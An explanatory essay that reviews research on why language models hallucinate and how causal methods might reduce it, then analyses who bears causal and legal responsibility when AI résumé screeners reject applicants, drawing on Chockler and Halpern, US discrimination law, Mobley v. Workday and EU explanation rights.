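The causal account is that models generate statements based on what co-occurs in text instead of what is true. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, imagine asking a model how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. Both names are common in writing about astronomy, so the model may describe the influence fluently, even though Aristotle lived many centuries before Galileo. The same model often gives both men's dates correctly when asked directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that newer models are less likely to make this mistake.

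Fokoué (2026) states the diagnosis formally in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. Training teaches a model P(Y | X), the probability of a continuation given the text before it, not P(Y | do(X)). For later training, when a model learns from a reward that estimates human preferences, Fokoué proposes averaging the reward over irrelevant features of the context so that they can't make a false answer look better. The argument is theoretical and treats every hallucination as a causal failure.

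### Facts seen once and tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation that doesn't mention causes. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They test this judge on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and prove that

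error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (true answers / false answers) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities that the model and the training text give to statements above the threshold. The first stage of training tends to make δ small. For a birthday, the ratio of true to false answers is also small, at 1 to 364. If the birthday never appears in the training text, the judge does no better than chance and is wrong half the time, so the model will almost always write a wrong date.

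The theorem also roughly predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low, but most tests discourage this. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing never lowers the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 −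 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is lower than the 0 points for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Ackermann and Emanuilov believe that hallucination can't be eliminated from current architectures because a model must always continue the text, but "I don't know" is also a continuation. OpenAI's summary of Kalai and colleagues' research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still did so.

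### Which failures each account explains

When a language model invents a reference, it lacks a fact and generates a plausible substitute, which is hard to describe as confounding. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a forerunner of the statistical account, uses citations of non-existent articles as an example. The words in a made-up title may often occur together, but no common cause is distorting the model's estimate of a real relationship. The missing-fact explanation also fits an invented licence, especially if the prompt calls for an entry for every requirement and doesn't allow "not stated".

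Misreadings can have several causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The right answer is 1, and the word was in the prompt. They attribute the mistake mainly to a poor model, made worse by processing text in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, counts letters reliably. Confounding doesn't explain this error, but it could explain others, such as when a stereotype makes a model misread who did what.

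The causal account works best for bad inferences. People often write that employment gaps are a bad sign, and a model can repeat this without evidence that a gap affects anyone's work. Kalai and colleagues discuss such cases only briefly, as errors that models copy from their training text.

### When a surname suggests a birthplace

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested the effect of correlations by building them into synthetic data. They wrote profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, such as birth city and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small models on half of the profiles, then asked the models about people who were in the training data and people who were not.

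As ρ rose, methods for detecting hallucinations worked less well, whether they used the model's confidence or its internal activations. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in their training data also became less effective, and the models recalled fewer facts about people who were. Increasing model size from 100 million to a billion parameters didn't help, though even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

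Existing models showed a similar pattern on a set of short factual questions. For each question, Wang and colleagues measured how often the things named in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those named in the model's answer. When they appeared together more often, GPT-5 and three other models were more confident and gave the same answer more consistently. This part of the study is observational, so other differences between the questions may explain some of the pattern.

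The controlled experiment also shows a weakness in the formal version of the causal account. Suppose there are ten cities and ρ = 0.9. The city that matches a stranger's surname is then their birthplace with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Changing someone's surname wouldn't change where they were born, so a model that relied only on P(city | do(surname)) would ignore the surname and guess correctly only 10% of the time. To avoid false answers, the model needs either the person's actual birthplace or a reason to abstain.

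Confidence targets don't fully solve this problem either. A model told to answer only above 90% confidence should name the matching city, since its confidence is 91%. It will then be wrong about the 9% of people who don't fit the pattern. An employer may accept that error rate on average, but each of those people still has a false statement in their assessment, and the model's high confidence gives the employer no warning.

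### Training models to draw a graph first

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, tried to reduce false outputs by teaching models to write out a causal graph before answering. They took questions from CLadder, the set of generated causal problems, and had DeepSeek-R1 list the variables, draw the arrows, reason from the graph and answer. They kept only the examples with correct answers. They then expanded about 6,400 examples to 25,368 by shuffling the order of the variables and arrows. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities.

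The researchers compared the trained models with the same models before this training, prompted with the best of five methods. They also trained a version on the questions and answers alone, without graphs or reasoning. They tested the models on CLadder and on HaluEval, which pairs factual samples with hallucinated ones and tests whether a model can tell them apart. Guessing scores about 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

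| Model | CLadder: prompting | CLadder: answers only | CLadder: graphs | HaluEval: prompting | HaluEval: answers only | HaluEval: graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 92.4 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 52.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 47.0 | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 92.8 | 46.9 | 49.1 | 51.7 |

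Li and colleagues report a 10% improvement on HaluEval, but the gains over the best prompting method are between 0.2 and 4.9 percentage points. With 1,500 judgements per model, chance can move a score by about 2.5 points, so only Llama's result is clearly better than guessing. Even Llama was right on only 44.8% of the question-answering part.

The large gains are on CLadder, whose questions contain patterns that a program can learn without the graph. Training on answers alone brought Llama to 87%, about the same score as the random forest described earlier. On 212 questions from WIQA, a different test of cause and effect, three of the four models gained about three percentage points, or six or seven questions. The fourth, Baichuan2, rose from 33.5% to 50%.

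These results don't show that the graph itself helped, because the answers-only version left out the written reasoning too. A fairer comparison would have included a third version trained on ordinary reasoning without a graph. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) reports that training two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on written reasoning substantially reduced false claims that one thing caused another. Average accuracy rose from 53% to 66% in one model and from 56% to 63% in the other. Prompting the models, or training them on labels alone, did little. The benefit in Li and colleagues' experiment may likewise come from practice in reasoning.

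A model may also write a correct graph and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training Li and colleagues used, generally weakened the causal structure of models' reasoning. Researchers could test for this by editing the graph after the model writes it and checking whether the answer changes.

Later work gives the method little support. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) trained models that process images on 49,500 causal examples and found that this didn't consistently reduce how often they described objects that weren't there. *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' result as a significant reduction in hallucination but doesn't replicate it.

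### Changing the stereotype in the text

A stereotype can make a model contradict the text it was given. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* with short stories about several people. In one, two neighbours receive bad news, and the one with post-traumatic stress disorder has to calm the one with wavy hair to keep her from breaking a coffee table. The model must identify who reacted violently. The text implies it was the neighbour with wavy hair, but a stereotype about mental illness points to the other one.

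The researchers wrote three versions of each story: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it, and a neutral one in which both people have the same social attribute. Everything else stayed the same. They tested seven models on stereotypes about age, disability, gender, religion and social class. Five were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and two were older OpenAI models.

Of the 105 pairwise comparisons between versions, 85 showed a significant difference. Stories that contradicted a stereotype produced significantly more errors than stories that fitted it in 32 of 35 comparisons, and more than neutral stories in 34 of 35. In the extra errors, the models chose the other person in the stereotyped pair rather than a bystander. They were nearly as confident in these mistakes as in their correct answers, which again makes the mistakes hard to detect.

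The study gives better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Its main measure is the statistic from McNemar's test, which grows with the number of stories. A value of 10 is clearly significant, but it could come from a set of 1,600 pairs in which 100 differed in one direction and 60 in the other, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini made errors in fewer than 6% of stories of every type, while the smallest Llama model exceeded 20%.

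For an employer, the result means that a screening model may mainly misread candidates who don't fit expectations. When comparing a 60-year-old programmer with a 25-year-old salesperson, it might credit the salesperson with the programming experience. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of error but didn't try to reduce it. An employer could adapt their method by swapping ages or names between two résumés and asking the model factual questions about each candidate.

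### Switching off attention heads

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, intervened inside the model and looked for attention heads that support confident mistakes on four-choice questions. An attention head is a component that carries information from one part of the text to another, and a model has hundreds of them.

1. They sort up to 40 sample questions into four classes, according to whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the model's confidence was at least 50%.
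2. For each class, they attach an adjustable gate to every head and tune the gates so that the model keeps giving its original answers. They do this twice, once with pressure to turn heads off and once with pressure to keep them on.
3. They treat a head as supporting that class of answer if it stays on both times.
4. They list the heads that support confident mistakes, along with those that don't support confident correct answers, and rank them by the strength of their scores.
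5. They switch off the top eight or ten heads, depending on the model, for every later question.

Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If a model averages 80% confidence in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap is 10 points. The table compares the method with temperature scaling, a simple adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its answers. The tests cover general knowledge (MMLU) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA).

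| Model and test | Accuracy: temperature scaling | Accuracy: heads off | Calibration error: temperature scaling | Calibration error: heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 60.1% | 61.2% | 5.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | 57.5% | 57.7% | 5.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 66.5% | 67.3% | 6.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Mistral 7B, MedMCQA | 48.7% | 48.5% | 6.0 points | 3.8 points |

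The models' confidence became somewhat more accurate, but they gave about as many wrong answers as before. A model that guessed on every four-choice question with 25% confidence could have a calibration error of zero. Better calibration helps an employer only if somebody acts on it, for example by reading the résumés the model is unsure about.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that particular heads cause confident mistakes. Switching off all the heads that supported such mistakes cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off a random set of the same size lowered accuracy about as much. Many of the heads that supported confident mistakes evidently support correct answers too. The full method also improved calibration less on confident mistakes, its main target, than on correct answers with low confidence.

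Ren and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions make confidence easy to define, and that longer answers would need more work. A screener that answers only "yes" or "no" on whether to interview an applicant would fit the method. But the employer would also need sample decisions with known right answers, and it doesn't have those for the people it rejected.

### From benchmarks to résumés

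None of the three experiments involved real decisions about people. Most of the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the larger models now in use may make different mistakes. The best-supported causal finding is that stereotypes cause misreadings, and knowing this helps an auditor decide what to test. The evidence that causal training reduces false outputs is much weaker.

An employer can catch many false outputs by comparing each statement with the résumé, without using a causal method. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, uses this comparison to check a model's reported assessments and reasons. It notes that consistency with the résumé doesn't show whether a reason faithfully describes the model's internal computation.

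The employer could require the screener to quote the résumé line that supports each qualification, or write "not stated". A simple program can then confirm that the quoted line exists. A false inference can still pass this check if it is drawn from a true fact, such as a year out of work. To contest that inference, the applicant needs to know that the model relied on the gap and what evidence the employer has that gaps affect performance.

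## Whether finding the cause settles who is responsible

Suppose the applicant learns that a year out of work caused the low score. Somebody still has to answer for the rejection. A vendor supplied the screener, an employer switched it on and chose the cut-off, and a reviewer let the score stand. Each helped cause the rejection, but they may not be equally responsible for it or equally to blame. The reviewer, for example, may have had no way of knowing that the screener penalised gaps in employment.

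### When either cause would have been enough

Under the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test works well when an employer rejects an applicant only if a language model gives them a low score and a reviewer confirms it. The applicant would have got an interview if the score had been higher or the reviewer had not confirmed it, so the low score and the reviewer's confirmation are both causes of the rejection.

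The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the outcome. Suppose an employer rejects anyone who fails either of two independent filters. One is a language model that marks down employment gaps. The other is a keyword search that misses a nursing licence because the applicant spelled out its name instead of abbreviating it. An applicant who fails both filters would still have been rejected if the employer had used only one of them, so the test implies that neither filter caused the rejection.

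Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this problem by letting other facts vary. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use their definition, under which A caused B if three conditions hold:

1. A and B both happened.
2. In some imagined circumstances, B depends on A. Those circumstances must leave B in place as long as A is, even if any of the steps between A and B return to their actual values.
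3. A includes nothing superfluous.

If the keyword search had found the licence, the rejection would have depended on the model, so the model is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the search. Legal theory has a similar idea in Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Halpern (2014) compares this test with the structural definition in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*.

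The second condition matters when one cause pre-empts another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Both throws are causes if the causal model includes only the throws and the shattering, but only Suzy's is a cause if the model also includes which rock hit the bottle.

Employers often screen job applicants in stages. If an employer runs a vendor's language model first and applies its own keyword search only to the applicants who remain, the search never processes an applicant the model rejected. The search is then not a cause of the rejection, although it would have rejected the same applicant. An employer could remove its own filter from the list of causes just by running the vendor's filter first.

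### Degrees of responsibility

Even the improved definition says only whether something is a cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter is a cause of the victory, just as each of the six would be in a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern distinguish the two cases with a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor makes the difference. In the 6–5 election, k = 0, so each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before a given voter's choice makes the difference, so each voter has degree 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

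| How the employer rejects the applicant | Language model | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a low score and the reviewer lets it stand | 1 | Reviewer: 1 |
| Two independent filters both reject | 1/2 | Keyword search: 1/2 |
| The model rejects first, so the search never runs | 1 or 1/2 | Keyword search: 0 |
| Ten independent filters all reject | 1/10 | Each other filter: 1/10 |

The degree in the third row is uncertain because it depends on which hypothetical cases we allow. If we may suppose that the search still rejects nobody when the model passes the applicant, the model alone makes the difference and has degree 1. If that is too unrealistic, because the search would have missed the licence, we must change the search as well, and the model's degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in Suzy's throw.

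These degrees need not add up to 1. In the first row they add up to 2, so a court could not use them as shares to divide damages. They also ignore some differences between parties. Suppose an applicant needs approval from a model and at least one of two reviewers, but all three reject the application. Each has degree 1/2, because one other decision would have to change before its own could affect the outcome. The degrees are equal even though the applicant needed the model's approval and only one reviewer's.

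*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) proposes using the Shapley value, which does divide responsibility into shares. If the three change their decisions one at a time, each one's share is the fraction of the six possible orders in which its change is the one that saves the application. The model's change does so in four orders and each reviewer's in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. However, the Shapley value gives 1/2 each in both of the first two rows of the table, so it doesn't distinguish a reviewer who could have prevented the rejection alone from a filter that could not.

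The last row of the table shows a problem for anyone who wants accountable decisions. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers don't want any component to have a high degree of responsibility for a system's success, because they want the system to keep working if one component fails. In hiring, the same redundancy would let each of ten vendors claim that its filter barely mattered.

### What each party could have known

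Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. It is the average of the action's degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by the probability of each. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has live bullets but not which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

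Now suppose an employer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new screener rewards membership of the useless club instead of training. If it does, switching it on has degree 1 for the rejection of a trained non-member. If it doesn't, the degree is 0. The employer's blame is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

A paired test would have shown that the screener rewards the club. With that knowledge, both the probability and the blame would have been close to 1. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor knew, but high given what the medical literature and a blood-pressure check would have shown. A lawyer for the patient's family would argue for the second standard.

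The formula can't determine which standard is right. A standard based only on actual knowledge would reward ignorance, because an employer could keep its blame low by not testing its screener. The measure also leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern accept are necessary for moral judgement. The degree of responsibility works better as a description, since Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites evidence that it roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

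### Causation in American discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court interpreted "because of" as a but-for test, in which courts change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes, much as in a paired test. The Court added that an event can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't escape liability by naming another factor that contributed.

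In 1991, Congress addressed decisions that have two sufficient causes. An applicant can now win a claim of intentional discrimination under Title VII by showing that a protected attribute was a motivating factor, even if other factors also motivated the decision. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision without considering that attribute is still liable, but a court can't award damages or order it to hire the applicant. Age claims fall under a different statute, and in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) the Supreme Court held that they require but-for causation.

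In a disparate-impact claim, the applicant doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. Once the applicant has traced unequal results to a particular practice, the employer has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can win by identifying an equally useful and less discriminatory practice that the employer refuses to adopt. If the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the statute allows the applicant to challenge the whole process as one practice. That could help someone who can't tell how much of a rejection came from the model and how much from the reviewer.

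An employer that did not know its screener selected unequally may be liable for the disparate impact without being to blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense.

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from such cases. An executive order of April 2025 directed them, as far as possible, to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, and Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the legal landscape since then as fractured. Neither the order nor the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 repeals the statute, and private applicants can still sue under it.

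### The vendor's liability in *Mobley v. Workday*

In the leading American case on AI screening, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells the software, rather than the employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he submitted more than 100 applications through the software and was rejected every time. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour.

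Workday replied that a software vendor isn't an employer. The federal judge rejected that argument in part and let the main claims proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024). Title VII and the corresponding laws on age and disability count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Workday could therefore be liable if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. Lin distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote.

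At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about an imaginary vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, which the vendor knows but the employers using it don't. The employers help cause the rejections by using the tool, but they don't intend to discriminate. The vendor does, but on Workday's reading the law doesn't cover the vendor. Nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination, even if everyone agreed on the causes and on who knew what. Lin concluded that the statute includes the word "agent" to close this gap.

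Lin also found it plausible that the software had caused a disparity. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin relied on the number of rejections, their timing and the allegation that Workday trained its systems on biased data. That was enough for the case to continue but would be weak proof at trial. A rejection within an hour suggests automation, but a filter that checks only for a required certificate would be just as fast.

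In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Workday had objected that their qualifications differed. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court answered that they shared an injury, being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates." The applicants must therefore prove what caused that injury rather than what caused their rejection. Someone the employer would have turned down anyway can't show that the software caused their rejection, but might show that it denied them a fair comparison.

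A further ruling in June 2026 let claims under California law proceed. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, explain that under that law an agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct, and that Workday had argued it couldn't be liable where its customers weren't. One applicant, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software can infer disability from employment gaps and medical leave. The court has not yet decided whether any of these allegations is true.

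Evidence has been hard to get. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The judge also held that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data, because its contracts say the customers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Both sets of records bear on what Workday knew and what its software did.

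Binkyte and colleagues describe *Pickett*, a New Jersey case about a DNA-matching program, in which experts estimated that reverse-engineering the program could take eight and a half years. They argue that a fair trial requires both sides to have access to the evidence needed to prove causation.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that it made none of the challenged decisions and that nothing shows its AI features scored most of those who joined. It also says that the applicants' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

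Workday also argues that its software can't have caused a disparity if it made no difference to the results. The applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications everywhere end in rejection or silence, so both groups of employers would produce these outcomes even if the software lowered older applicants' chances by a third. A useful comparison would need to include the rejection rates of older and younger applicants in both groups and allow for other differences between the employers.

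### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Workday's main defence is that people at each employer make the decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how independent such decisions are. They recruited people online and gave them four minutes each time to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four were similarly qualified men, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Because participants had to choose three, anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to favour one group.

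Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that favoured neither group, mostly favoured one group, or favoured only one group. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 choices across 16 occupations. The table gives the estimated share of choices that favoured White candidates.

| Candidates the advice favoured | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
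| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White | 75% | 70% |
| Only White | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

People followed the advice in whichever direction it leaned. Even those who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only the other group. Hiring experience made no clear difference, though most participants had little. Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing shifted some choices about 13 percentage points away from stereotypes, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant.

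The experiment shows that reviewers let a biased model decide between equally good candidates, which matters when many applicants are close to the cut-off. Following the model's advice never meant choosing a worse candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers would reject a better one on that advice.

The figures for high-status jobs give a rough idea of how often the advice was decisive. When the advice favoured White candidates, 90.4% of choices did too, against 48.8% when the advice was balanced. The biased advice must therefore have changed at least 41.6 choices in every 100, which is 46% of the 90.4 that favoured White candidates. At most, it changed all 51.2 that would have gone the other way, which is 57%. So for any one choice that followed the biased advice, the chance that the advice made the difference is between 46% and 57%. Civil courts usually ask whether something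 is more likely than not, and this range falls on both sides of 50%. A claim about the whole pattern of choices is much easier to prove than a claim about a single choice.

The fact that most people would have done the same doesn't lower the reviewer's degree of responsibility. If a rejection needs the reviewer's consent, the degree is 1, however unlikely the reviewer was to refuse. The experiment affects blame instead. A reviewer who sees one set of similar candidates can't tell that the advice is biased, because the bias appears only over many decisions. The employer can see those decisions together, so it should usually bear more of the blame.

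*Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person positioned to take the blame for a system they can't control. Reviewers see a recommendation but not how the system reached it, and the record then shows their approval as a human decision. Montgomery argues that oversight is real only if someone can challenge, override or explain the system. A reviewer who has four minutes, is given no reasons and must meet a quota of rejections doesn't meet that standard.

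A reviewer can still be at fault, for example if they approve a rejection after noticing that the screener misread the résumé. An employer that wants reviewers' judgement to count could have them record a decision before they see the score. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose the two groups at similar rates when they had no advice. The employer could also track how often reviewers overrule the model for each group of applicants. If reviewers almost never overrule it, the employer has little basis for saying that a person decided.

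### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about this right, C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

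The Court held that the company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the interests on each side.

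A paired test can help explain a score by showing, for example, that an applicant would have received a 6 instead of a 4 without the employment gap. A reason written by the model may not reflect what caused the score, and even from an accurate reason, the applicant can't learn who decided that gaps should count.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer might try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A résumé score might also count as an automated decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. The employer's records of overruled scores are therefore important evidence.

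The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a right that applies even when a person makes the final decision. Under Article 86, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists systems that filter job applications as high-risk. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but in June the European Parliament voted to postpone the obligations for such systems to December 2027, as Montgomery reports. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, and whether applicants can already rely on it may depend on whether these systems legally count as high-risk before the postponed rules take effect.

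### Who draws the graph

The parties to a dispute have reasons to prefer different causal graphs. In Workday's account, the recruiter's judgement causes the rejection, and the software only informs that judgement. In Mobley's, the software's output directly causes the rejection. The rock-throwing example shows that adding a variable can remove a cause or change its degree of responsibility, without anyone saying anything false. A vendor could include the recruiter's final click but leave out the default settings that determined which applicants the recruiter saw.

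Some of these disagreements are about facts. Server logs can show whether a rejection went out before anyone opened the application, and how often recruiters overruled the score can show how much they relied on it. Binkyte and colleagues suggest starting from a graph that an algorithm infers from data, then having experts correct it and decide which mediators an employer can justify using. This makes the assumptions visible, although each side may hire experts who support its own version of the graph.

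Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same causal graph. A technician who could have switched off the screener that morning has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the day's rejections, the same as the manager who bought it. But the manager is more responsible because choosing a fair selection procedure was part of the manager's job, and no arrow in the graph represents that duty.

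Legal duties can also change while the causal facts stay the same. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive reports that the company cited two federal appeals courts that had reached that conclusion. The California court had taken the opposite view in 2017. So the same screener could reject two equally qualified 60-year-olds for the same reason, and only one would have a claim under that law, depending on where they sued.
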